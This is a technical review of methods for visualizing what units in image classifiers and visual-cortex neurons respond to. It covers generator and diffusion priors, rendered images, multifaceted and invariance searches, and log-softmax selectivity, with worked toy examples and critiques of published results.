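The 83% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it was measured on 30 selected objects against a plain background and is being compared with accuracy on photographs from all 1,000 classes. Alcorn and colleagues also used the classifier's accuracy to help select the objects, which removed those whose renders it often misclassified. But Ollikka and colleagues obtained a similar result with other objects and newer networks. When they turned the objects only 10° from the usual pose, the five vision networks classified between 91.1% and 100% of the renders correctly. This is good evidence that the rotation, rather than the rendering, caused the failures on rotated objects. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs on the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified, and reproduced the poses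 with their 3D objects.

These checks are much weaker for hidden units. A classifier can label a render correctly while many of its units respond differently than they would to a photograph, particularly units in early layers that respond to fine texture or camera noise. Beilharz and Wallis address one difference between renders and photographs by converting the renderer's raw light intensities, which have no upper limit, to the range of ordinary image files before passing them to the network. One could test a unit directly by running both images of matched pairs, like those of Alcorn and colleagues, through the network and checking whether the unit's activations agree. Alcorn and colleagues used their pairs only to judge by eye how realistic the renders looked.

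## How much of a realistic picture comes from the unit

A render of a school bus contains a bus because someone loaded the 3D model. When a learned image model produces the picture, it is harder to tell whether its contents came from the unit or the image model. Nguyen and colleagues argue in their 2016 paper on DGN-AM that if a search from scratch, without a learned image model, for a "lawn mower" unit also produces grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass.

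The objection is that the image model learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might draw grass even if the unit does not respond to it. The dispute is about how much of the picture's recognizable content came from the image model's training rather than from the unit.

### An example with two pixels

An invented example is small enough to work out by hand. It is only an illustration, and no real network is this simple. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels relative to mid-grey, so that negative values are darker than grey. The unit's activation is

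a = 2x₁ − x₂

so the unit responds to contrast, with the first pixel bright and the second dark. To stop the search from simply raising the brightness, every image must have length 1, meaning x₁² + x₂² = 1. Three searches then give three different pictures:

| Search | Images it can reach | Best picture (x₁, x₂) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search over pixels | Any image of length 1 | (0.894, −0.447) | 2.24 |
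| Generator | Only images with two equal pixels | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.71 |
| Renderer | A shadow can darken the second pixel, but only down to mid-grey (0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁) | (1, 0) | 2 |

The free search recovers the unit's own weights, scaled to length 1. The generator's picture doesn't show the contrast, so someone who saw only that picture would think the unit responds to overall brightness. The activation of 0.71 is a warning sign only to someone who knows that 2.24 is possible. The renderer does much better because its one adjustable factor, the shadow, happens to be close to what the unit responds to. Its picture shows the direction of the contrast, but not that the unit would respond more strongly if the second pixel were darker than grey.

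To imitate the softer limits of a diffusion model, drop the length limit and suppose that photographs follow a Gaussian distribution p(x) centred on grey, in which each pixel has variance 1 and the two pixels have a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs also tend to be similar. Multiplying p(x) by exp(a(x)) gives more weight to images with high activation. The result is another Gaussian with the same spread, whose mean is

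x₁ = 1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.1

x₂ = 0.9 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0.8

The activation at this point is 2 × 1.1 − 0.8 = 1.4. The second pixel is now bright, even though its brightness lowers the activation. Like the grass, it appears because it usually accompanies the first pixel. Giving the activation more weight doesn't help in this example, because multiplying by exp(2a(x)) moves the mean to (2.2, 1.6), the same pattern at twice the strength.

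Averaging all the photographs in this distribution with an activation of exactly 1.4 would also give (1.1, 0.8), so this picture correctly shows what ordinary photographs with that activation look like. But it gives the wrong impression of how the second pixel affects the activation. Darkening that pixel from 0.8 to 0 without changing the first raises the activation from 1.4 to 2.2. To discover this, someone would have to change the pixel and measure the activation again.

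### The smallest departure from natural images

The product in the last example is the distribution Zhou and colleagues recommend, p(x) · exp(β · a(x)), with β = 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this *tilted distribution* is the closest to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure how far a distribution q is from p by the KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise.

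The proof is short. Write q_β for the tilted distribution and Z for the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Then any distribution q satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z

Every distribution q with the same average activation as q_β has the same last two terms, and the first term is zero only when q is q_β. So q_β is the closest of these distributions to natural images. As β rises, the average activation of q_β grows at a rate equal to the variance of the activation. In the two-pixel example the variance is 1.4, so β = 2 gives an average of 2.8.

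The equation also implies that if a method can produce only some distributions, such as those a text prompt can specify, its images must depart further from natural ones than the activation requires. The excess is at least KL(q‖q_β).

This is a principled way to avoid adding content by hand, but it doesn't separate the lawn mower from the grass, because the tilted distribution retains correlations between things in natural images. Correlation also made the second pixel bright. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence the model uses.

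But real units are not linear and photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so raising β can change what a picture shows. Zhou and colleagues arranged synthesized images for one feature by activation. At low activation, the images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At high activation, they consistently contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Comparing activation levels helps distinguish the ball from its usual setting in this case, but they chose this single example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the comparison works.

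### One peak or many samples

Pixel methods that maximize activation minus a penalty return only the most probable image under such a combined distribution, rather than sampling from it. Zhou and colleagues object that this image can be very unlike a typical sample.

Their example is a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, such as one over images with 100 independent pixels, each with mean 0 (grey) and variance 1. The most probable image is uniform grey, but hardly any sample looks like it. Samples look like static and have a length of about √100 = 10. By the bound they derive, fewer than one in a million has a length below 5.

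A peak can be atypical but may still be informative. When we tilt a Gaussian distribution, its peak moves exactly as far as its average. The peak therefore shows what the activation changed, without the random detail in each sample. Leaving out that detail could help someone who wants to know which parts of a picture come from the unit.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the approaches on a two-dimensional toy distribution, and their sampler stayed closest to the original distribution at equal average activation. The comparison was uneven because the penalty they gave the optimizer pushed points in one direction and was unrelated to the distribution, while their sampler received the exact gradient of log p at every noise level.

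### EnergyDPS on DINOv3

The EnergyDPS sampler works much like the Energy Guided Diffusion of Pierzchlewicz and colleagues. In both, a diffusion model provides the prior, and the unit's gradient steers each denoising step.

EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. Exact sampling would require knowing how the tilt changes as noise is added to the images, and nobody has a formula for that. Another network could learn it, but each feature and each value of β would need its own training run, which is impractical with thousands of features. Zhou and colleagues also switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, which prevents extreme images but is another departure from the tilted distribution.

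The test of EnergyDPS used 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The test compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which searches over pixels, and *Diffexplainer*, which searches over prompt vectors. Each method was tuned to activate the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most.

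Four people and two AI models then rated the results. For each feature and method, a rater saw a grid of four synthesized images without the method's name. The rater wrote a short description of what the images had in common and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly they showed it. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality that need no reference image.

| | MACO | *Diffexplainer* | EnergyDPS |
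|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| Mean score, four people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Score, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Score, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but this was a small pilot study by the people who developed the method. The human raters also disagreed a lot about how much better it was. One gave it 3.57 on average and MACO 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. The plain averages of the four human raters' individual scores are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. These differ slightly from the reported means and reverse the order of the two lower methods.

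It is also unclear which method the raters saw as the MACO baseline. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a direct search over pixels that is stable under simple transformations. The MACO method that Fel and colleagues published instead fixes the strength of each frequency and searches only over phases.

The automatic scores are weaker evidence because they are higher for natural-looking images, which a diffusion model is trained to produce. The NRQM results are also reported inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues write that EnergyDPS scored about the same as MACO and higher than the prompt method, but in their table it scored about the same as the prompt method and far higher than MACO. In a later layer, EnergyDPS's QualiCLIP advantage over MACO nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.428 and 0.427.

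Even the human scores don't fully measure faithfulness, because images with a clear shared theme score high whether or not that theme is the reason the unit responds. Matching the activations ensures that every method's images activate the feature, but grass that appears with a lawn mower in all four images would still look like part of the theme.

### Same activation, different pictures

Some smaller experiments by Zhou and colleagues bear more directly on where the content comes from. In one, they added a second objective to EnergyDPS, agreement with a text prompt describing a great white shark under water. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the agreement score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly. When they guided the search towards a reference image, the pictures came to resemble it at about the same activation.

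The warning against adding an outside task to the search also applies to image priors, since a prior is a term in the objective that is separate from the unit. If many different images activate a feature equally, something other than the feature has to determine which one appears.

They then replaced the ImageNet-trained diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and NRQM barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the results. The small drop also suggests that the scores depend little on how well the prior suits the feature. A model that has learned only faces is a poor prior for features that seem to respond to candles, mesh or tennis balls, yet its pictures still scored higher than MACO's on both measures.

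Other results suggest that the unit contributes a good deal. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, the average activation was about 0.001 on 2,000 images from the diffusion model without guidance, and 16.17 on images made with guidance. The prior alone almost never produces what activates this feature, so that content must come from the unit's gradient, though the prior may still fill in everything around it.

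Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random features, and had GPT-5.4 score the pictures. Features averaged 2.90 and neurons 2.24, and 74% of the features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of the neurons. The study aimed to show that neurons mix several concepts, but the comparison is also useful evidence that the unit matters. Both sets of pictures came from the same diffusion model, so if the model were the source of the shared themes, the neurons' pictures should have had them about as often. The scores come from a single AI rater, however.

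The type of prior can also make a search fail. DEXTER, which is limited to prompts made of real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature with a wing-like pattern, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to visual detail that words can't specify. They show this failure for only one feature, and an unstable search may have contributed.

### Testing a generator on known answers

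In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They arranged for units to respond most strongly to unnatural images, then checked whether DGN-AM would produce such images.

They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network, they altered the photographs by cutting each into quarters and reassembling the quarters in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. The generator was the usual one, trained only on unaltered photographs.

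For classes with ordinary photographs, the pictures often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. For the altered classes, they showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, matching what each network had learned. The global structure, colour and sharpness in DGN-AM's pictures therefore did not come only from the generator. This is strong evidence because the correct result for each class was known in advance. The generator in the two-pixel example would have failed such a test because it can draw only equal pixels.

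The test has limits. Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how much the generator shifted them towards normal photographs. Each alteration also affected every image in a class, so the unit had a strong, consistent preference. A hidden unit that responds to one odd detail in an otherwise normal scene would be a harder case. Wang and Ponce point out that this generator, DeePSim, can produce even colour-inverted and scrambled images. We therefore can't assume that a stricter generator such as BigGAN would succeed.

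A second experiment addressed pictures that lacked a whole object. DGN-AM's pictures for dogs, for example, often showed patches of fur instead of an animal with four legs. Nguyen and colleagues picked five classes whose pictures didn't show the object in a standard view: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the standard views from each class into a new class and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The pictures for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet and a tabby from the front. The pictures for the original five classes, which kept the remaining images, looked much as before.

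So DGN-AM drew whole objects when the training images showed them, and often didn't when the images were varied. A generator that imposed a centred object on every unit would not have behaved this way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that standard views were too rare in the original classes. Standard views made up only 2% of the school bus images and 3% of the tabby cat images, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, whose pictures showed the whole object. That can't be the full explanation, because the figures for cups (18%) and joysticks (19%) are almost the same, yet joysticks, unlike cups, were among the classes whose pictures usually came out well.

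Another experiment compared a normally trained network with two that had overfitted after training on only part of ImageNet. The normal network classified 57.4% of new photographs correctly, and the other two 20.2% and 31.5%. With the same generator, the weaker networks gave worse pictures, so quality depends partly on the network. But the pictures were still recognizable, even those from the network with 20.2% accuracy. That network may have learned more about the objects than its accuracy suggests, or the generator may have made up for what it hadn't learned. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

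### Changing the generator and keeping the neuron

In their study of macaque neurons, Wang and Ponce ran two searches for each neuron, using a different generator each time. One used BigGAN, which produces images of objects, and the other used DeePSim, whose images look more like textures.

The program mixed the images from both searches in random order, so a change in the monkey's state or the quality of the recording would affect both searches. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. After discarding unstable and short sessions, Wang and Ponce had 154 pairs of searches.

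BigGAN's first images, before any optimization, produced higher firing rates than DeePSim's in all three brain areas, including V1. But in V1 and V4, DeePSim caught up within a few generations and finished ahead. For V4 neurons where both searches succeeded, DeePSim's final responses averaged 0.90 of the session's highest, and BigGAN's averaged 0.78. In the inferotemporal cortex, both averaged 0.82. A natural-looking image can therefore be a good first guess for a neuron without being close to the image that activates it most.

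For interpreting the pictures, it matters more whether the two generators gave similar results for the same neuron. For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a patchwork of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place. Wang and Ponce conclude that such neurons respond to local features that can appear in different whole images.

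To test this across neurons, they estimated which parts of the images best predicted each neuron's responses, separately for each generator, and compared the resulting maps. The median correlation was 0.13 for two maps from the same site and 0.004 for maps from different sites. They also compared the images themselves using ResNet-50 features. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same neuron and 0.397 for mismatched pairs.

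Both differences are statistically significant but small. The second is only about a fifth of the standard deviation between pairs, so an observer could seldom match up two pictures by this measure. Comparing whole images may dilute a match that involves only one small patch. The maps are more local, but they show where the important region is, not what it contains. Two maps from one neuron might also agree partly because its receptive field is in the same place. The results support a shared local feature on average, but judging any single neuron still requires looking at its pair of pictures.

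In the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim's images produced stronger responses between 50 and 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN's produced stronger ones from 110 milliseconds on, but the averages over the whole window were equal. Pairs of images with more different time courses also tended to look less alike, with a correlation of −0.29. So two images with the same average response may still activate a neuron in somewhat different ways.

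Wang and Ponce note that their generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, so the study can't show which difference matters. Both generators also learned from ImageNet, so a feature that appears in both pictures could still be something that usually accompanies the real cause of the unit's response in ImageNet photographs. If two such generators both drew grass under a lawn mower, someone would still have to remove the grass and measure the unit's response again to find out whether the grass mattered.

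## Whether the pictures cover everything a unit responds to

Removing the grass from a picture and measuring the unit again can show whether the grass matters, but it can't reveal a preferred input that none of the pictures contain. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. If ten searches for images that activate this unit all returned human faces, each picture would be accurate, but someone who saw only those ten would have no reason to suspect that the unit also responds to lion faces.

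People use the word "diversity" for three different properties of a set of pictures. For the face unit, they would look like this:

- Ten human faces against ten background colours merely look different. The unit may ignore the background.
- A human face and a lion face belong to different *facets*, visually distinct kinds of input that activate the same unit.
- A face turning slowly from left to right traces an *invariance* if the activation stays nearly constant throughout.

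Images between two facets usually activate the unit less than the facets do, whereas all images along an invariance activate it about equally. If every blend of a human face and a lion face also activated the unit strongly, the two faces would be the ends of one invariance. The average pixel distance between pictures can't distinguish these cases.

### Why random starts often agree

The easiest way to look for more facets is to repeat the search from different random images. But according to the survey, these searches often end in similar pictures. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts in small networks, and most of them ended in similar pictures.

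A toy version of the face unit shows one way this can happen. Suppose its activation is the larger of two numbers, h for human faces and l for lion faces. The gradient then comes only from whichever number is currently larger. If random noise gives h ≈ 1.0 and l ≈ 0.6, and both vary by about 0.1 from one noise image to another, h is larger at essentially every start. The searches therefore climb towards a human face, even if the best lion face would activate the unit more. Ten noise images may produce nearly the same activations in the network even though they differ at nearly every pixel.

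Random starts can also agree when a unit has an invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain invariance with two kinds of cell in V1. A *simple cell* responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation whose light and dark bars fall in particular places. A *complex cell* responds wherever the bars fall, so it is invariant to the *phase* of the stripes. The standard model of a complex cell adds the squared responses of two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart. At phase φ this gives cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, so the response is the same at every phase and random starts can end at different ones.

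A real cell is unlikely to be so exact. In a second model, the cell combines several simple cells with slightly uneven weights. Its response stays above 80% of the maximum at every phase, but one phase drives it slightly more than the rest, and gradient ascent converges on that phase. When Cadena and colleagues synthesized six images for this model, four of them were the same image, the one that drives the model most. The result looks just like that of a simple cell and doesn't show that the complex cell responds strongly at every phase.

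### Pictures that match the top nine photographs

A generator doesn't solve this problem by itself. For the "cardoon" output, Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's repetitive close-ups with the nine training photographs that activate the output most. The two sets were similar in content and variety. The survey shows the same resemblance for other units, using the nine validation images that activate each unit most.

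This agreement suggests that the pictures are faithful, because ranking photographs and searching a generator's codes are quite different procedures that give similar results for what activates the output most. But it also means that DGN-AM can miss the same facets as the top nine photographs do.

The later version, with noise and a learned prior over codes, came closer to the variety of random cardoon photographs, which is useful for getting typical pictures of the plant. It is less clear that this version better covers what the unit responds to, because people chose those photographs by label and some may activate the unit only weakly. This version also follows the gradient of the log of the class probability. As the probability approaches 1, that gradient shrinks, and the prior and the noise largely determine any further changes to the picture.

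This search can find both kinds of face only if the noise carries it across the weakly activating images between them, or if different runs start on different sides. Samplers such as EnergyDPS are meant to sample from a whole distribution instead of finding its peak, but they have a similar problem when they only approximate that distribution.

### Pushing the search towards other facets

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed choosing the starting points more carefully. Their method groups the training images, averages each group, and starts a search from each average. For the face unit, one search might start from an average human face and another from an average lion face.

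This works if the dataset contains both kinds, the grouping separates them, and each search stays near where it started. But some of the content in each result comes from the average image it started from. An average lion photograph may have a mane-coloured ring around the face, and if the unit ignores manes, the search may leave the ring in. *Feature Visualization* says this method had limited success. It also describes an older approach by Wei and colleagues, who clustered the network's activations over the training set and synthesized an image for the centre of each cluster.

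Olah and colleagues instead used the penalty on similarity mentioned earlier. For each image, they compute a table G from the activations in one layer, with an entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G(i, j) = sum over positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

An entry is large when the two channels tend to be active in the same places. The penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images, so the search favours images whose features occur in different combinations. Each entry sums over all positions, so moving a face sideways hardly changes the table. The penalty can therefore help separate human from lion faces, but it barely rewards images for showing that the unit tolerates a shift.

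For one unit in GoogLeNet, an ordinary search produced images with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the penalty, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For another unit, the images made with the penalty showed several types of ball, but didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf and tennis balls.

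A third approach is to activate a second unit together with the first. Nguyen and colleagues developed this for DGN-AM mainly to make art, but they noticed that it sometimes revealed a new facet. Activating "prison" and "candles" together produced a picture of the outside of a prison at night, and "American lobster" and "candles" produced one of people eating a lobster from a plate. For the face unit, one could activate the "lion" class output as well and check whether the face unit's activation stays high.

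Someone has to guess which second unit to use, and a person who already suspects that the first unit responds to lions could just show it a photograph of one. Trying all 1,000 class outputs avoids the guess, but only for facets that have a class. The second unit can also add unrelated content. Combining "gazelle" with "brambling" gave a bird with horns, which is not really a facet of the "brambling" output.

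### Searching for an invariance

Cadena and colleagues search for a small set of images at once. They choose x₁ to xₙ to maximize

sum of a(xᵢ) + α · sum of log p(xᵢ) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images)

The first two terms are the familiar activation and image prior. The prior has a low weight and is a learned image model, which makes this a generator method. The third term increases the distance between the two most similar images, measured in the activations of the preceding convolutional layer.

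The third term uses the smallest distance between any two pictures because a high average distance doesn't guarantee coverage. For example, suppose six striped patches differ only in phase. A set with three patches at one phase and three at the opposite phase has the same average squared pixel distance as a set with six evenly spaced phases. But the first set contains identical patches, so its smallest distance is zero, and only the evenly spaced set does well on the third term.

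The weight λ needs a limit, since a large enough value would favour images that differ greatly from one another but barely activate the unit. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time. For the complex-cell model, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum. The images then covered all phases evenly. At higher values, some of the images were no longer good stimuli for the cell.

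They applied this method to early layers of VGG-19, with a stricter limit of 90%. In one layer, the smallest distance between images was at least twice as large for every unit, and up to 100 times as large, as in a search without the third term. The increase was much smaller for units in a network with random weights, so training must have produced most of this invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the grid's position, orientation or background colour. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerated changes in colour and size, but not in position.

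ResNet-50 had far fewer phase-invariant units in comparable layers, although both networks classified ImageNet with similar accuracy. A search for a single best image per unit would probably have missed this difference.

The objective can also make a neuron look invariant when it isn't. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximize a whole channel. Cadena and colleagues point out that such a picture repeats the preferred pattern everywhere, whether or not a single neuron tolerates shifts. For one neuron that responds to a circular pattern with rays in one corner, maximizing the whole channel produced a field of slanted edges without the circular pattern.

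### From separate images to a continuous path

Six images leave out some of what a unit responds to. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to draw a continuous loop of images. The network takes a pixel's position and a number z between 0 and 2π and outputs the pixel's grey value, so each z gives a complete image. Training raises the neuron model's average activation over many values of z, and a second term in the training objective makes images with nearby z similar and images with distant z different. The network learns only from the neuron model's response, so it can't add objects learned from photographs.

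They extend the method from *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, by Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, with a way to compare neurons. The program shifts, rotates, stretches or skews one neuron's loop to activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. A simple cell's striped patch can fully activate a complex cell, but a complex cell's whole loop can't fully activate a simple cell. Running the comparison in both directions therefore shows when one neuron's preferred inputs are a subset of another's.

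The method found five groups in a model of 100 macaque V1 neurons. The two largest were simple and complex cells, and one of the smaller groups preferred checkerboard-like textures. Bashiri and colleagues then showed each loop to a second model with a different architecture, fitted to the same neurons. On average, each loop activated the matching neuron at 89% of the level reached by the second model's own loop, so the results are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. They could still reflect artifacts in the recordings, and nobody showed the images to the animals. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also describes a more complex invariance in mice.

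A loop suits phase because phase is circular, but it is a poor fit for the face unit. To get from human faces to lion faces without a jump, the loop would have to pass through intermediate images. If those activate the unit weakly, maximizing the average activation favours loops that stay with one kind of face. Searches for facets and searches for invariances therefore complement each other, because the first could find a lion face and the second could then explore how it can change.

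### The answer depends on how one measures distance

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues raises the question of how different two images should be, and by what measure, when similarity is penalized. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters.

The Stretch-and-Squeeze method starts from an image that strongly activates a unit and searches a generator's codes without using gradients. It tries to move as far as possible from the starting image in some layer while keeping the unit's activation as close as possible to its original value. It ranks an image below another only if the other is at least as good on both goals and better on one, rather than combining the goals into one score.

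They ran this on 77 class outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to fool it. When distance was measured in pixels, the resulting images differed from the starting image mainly in brightness and contrast. Measuring distance in a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, while measuring it in a deep layer gave changes such as a new viewpoint or several copies of the object. No single set of these images should be treated as showing the unit's full invariance.

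The pixel version produced images further from the starting image than rotating, shifting or resizing it did, and lowered the activation less than the most extreme of those changes did. But the activation still fell by 34% on average. Many of these images would not count as showing an invariance under the limits that Cadena and colleagues used.

The generator also limits what the search can find. If it can't produce static, for example, the search can't show that a unit tolerates static. The images for a normally trained ResNet-50 lacked the fine patterns usually found in preferred inputs for such networks, which Tausani and colleagues take as a sign that the generator strongly favours natural-looking images.

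Twenty-five people also tried to identify the objects in these images. For the robust network, they recognized its preferred inputs about as well as natural photographs, but did worse on invariant images when the search measured distance in deeper layers. So a network's preferred input for a class can be recognizable even though the network also responds to images that people find much harder to recognize.

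### Covering one factor densely

With a renderer, someone can turn a 3D model of a human head one degree at a time and record the face unit's activation in each of the 360 images. The resulting curve has no large gaps. It also shows the angles at which the unit stops responding, which a set of highly activating images leaves out. The pose and lighting sweeps for unit 521 gave this kind of information for one object.

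But this level of detail is possible only for a few factors at a time. Testing ten values for each of the nine factors in *MAPS* would take a billion images per object, so Galella and colleagues sampled 5,000 random combinations instead. Rendering also can't reveal the lion facet if the collection has no lion model.

Cadena and colleagues similarly object that any test with preset transformations measures only how well a unit tolerates those transformations, and can't reveal others. The search by Tausani and colleagues found changes well beyond rotation, shifting and resizing, which suggests that this limitation matters in practice. It would make sense to use an open-ended search first, to find out which changes are worth studying, and then a renderer to measure those that a 3D scene can reproduce.

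### Diversity that the unit ignores

A search that rewards differences between images first makes the changes that reduce activation least. Suppose the best human face activates the face unit at 10 and the best lion face at 9, and the unit ignores the background. We search for two images that maximize the sum of their activations plus λ times the distance between them. Measured in pixels, changing the background gives a distance of 5, changing the species gives 3, and changing both gives √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8.

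Two human faces on different backgrounds score 20 + 5λ, and a human and a lion on different backgrounds score 19 + 5.8λ. Any positive λ makes the backgrounds differ, because changing the background doesn't reduce activation. The lion appears only when λ exceeds about 1.2. If the distance measure gives the background a weight of 1 instead of 5, the lion appears when λ exceeds about 0.46, and the backgrounds still differ.

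The varied backgrounds correctly show that the unit ignores the background, but a reader may mistake a detail that appears in one picture for part of the unit's preference. The varied backgrounds would also have raised a diversity score before the lion appeared, so a high score doesn't mean the set covers more facets.

For an ordinary hidden unit, nobody has a complete list of facets to check the synthesized pictures against, but photographs can reveal omissions. One could run a large collection of photographs through the network, keep those that activate the unit strongly, and look for any that resemble none of the synthesized pictures. For example, if all ten synthesized pictures showed human faces and a photograph of a lion also activated the unit strongly, the pictures would have missed a facet. Finding no such photograph would be weaker evidence that the pictures cover everything, because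 the collection may also lack any facet they missed.

### Testing coverage on known units

Coverage can be scored if someone builds the unit. One could take two class outputs, such as "goldfish" and "school bus", rescale them so that the best photograph of each reaches 10, and define a new unit as the larger of the two. This requires no retraining, and the unit has at least two facets by construction. The test would then go as follows:

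1. Run each method many times on the new unit, with the same budget of images.
2. For each picture that activates the unit strongly, record which of the two outputs was larger.
3. Count how many methods found both, and how many runs they needed.
4. Weaken one facet, for example by multiplying the "goldfish" output by 0.7, and repeat.

The last step would show how weak a facet can become before a method misses it. A method could still pass the test by producing coloured static, so someone would also have to check that the pictures show fish and buses. Each output may also have several facets of its own, and although the test can detect when a method leaves out buses entirely, it can't detect when the method leaves out one kind of bus.

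The closest published tests use simulated cells with known invariances, such as the complex-cell model of Cadena and colleagues. Bashiri and colleagues built 36 cells, six each of six types, including cells with deliberately unusual invariances. They matched each true preferred input to the closest image they found, to check coverage, and each found image to the closest true input, to check for images the cell doesn't actually prefer. The similarity was high, and the method sorted the cells into the correct six types. However, all of these cells prefer striped patterns, which are much simpler than faces.

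Nguyen and colleagues came close to testing this for objects when they split five classes in two. The experiment showed that DGN-AM could draw the standard views of a school bus that were missing from its pictures for the original class. The original output may have responded only weakly to standard views, or the search may have missed them. Measuring that output's activation on photographs of standard views would help distinguish between these explanations.

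## Whether the pictures predict how the unit behaves

Suppose a search for the "hartebeest" output of a classifier returns a picture of a brown antelope, and a large collection of photographs turns up no facet that the picture misses. Someone who relies on the picture could still be wrong about how the output will respond to the next photograph. Faithfulness, in other words, covers several properties, and a picture can have some without the others. Four tests separate them:

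- **Activation:** does the picture activate the unit strongly?
- **Selectivity:** does it activate this unit more than the other units in the same layer?
- **Processing:** does it activate the unit by way of the same lower-layer units as natural images do?
- **Prediction:** can a person who has seen the picture predict the unit's response to new images?

Prediction is closest to what people usually want from a visualization. It is also the most expensive to test, because it needs participants.

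### Strong activation is the easy part

Most searches maximize activation, so their pictures usually pass the activation test, as the exaggerated faces that Bladon and Bent synthesized easily did. We therefore learn little when a picture passes and more when one fails. For example, the 3D shapes that Elumalai and colleagues optimized activated model neurons less than diffusion-guided images did, so those shapes can't be the inputs that the neurons prefer most.

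### Hartebeest or impala

Hartebeests and impalas are both brown antelopes, so a search that maximizes the raw "hartebeest" activation tends to raise the "impala" activation too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the "impala" unit can even end up more active than the "hartebeest" unit.

Maximizing the log of the softmax, as in the three-term update, counters this. The softmax turns the activations in a layer into shares that add up to 1:

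sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

A search on the raw activation follows ∂aᵢ/∂x. Taking the log of sᵢ and differentiating gives

∂log sᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x = Σⱼ sⱼ · (∂aᵢ/∂x − ∂aⱼ/∂x)

The search now moves in directions that raise the chosen unit's activation more than those of competing units, with each competing unit weighted by its current share.

In an invented example, "hartebeest" is at 10, "impala" is at 11 and all other classes are negligible. The shares are then 0.27 and 0.73. The search can make three changes to the image:

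| Change to the image | Effect on "hartebeest" | Effect on "impala" | Raw gradient | Log-softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browner coat | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Longer face | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Fainter black stripes on the rump | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2.19 |

The raw-score search mostly adds a brown coat, which both animals have. The log-softmax search doesn't change the coat but lengthens the face, and a long face is distinctive of hartebeests. However, most of its changes remove the impala's stripes, which don't affect the "hartebeest" activation at all. This is the standard explanation for why *Feature Visualization* got better-looking images from raw scores.

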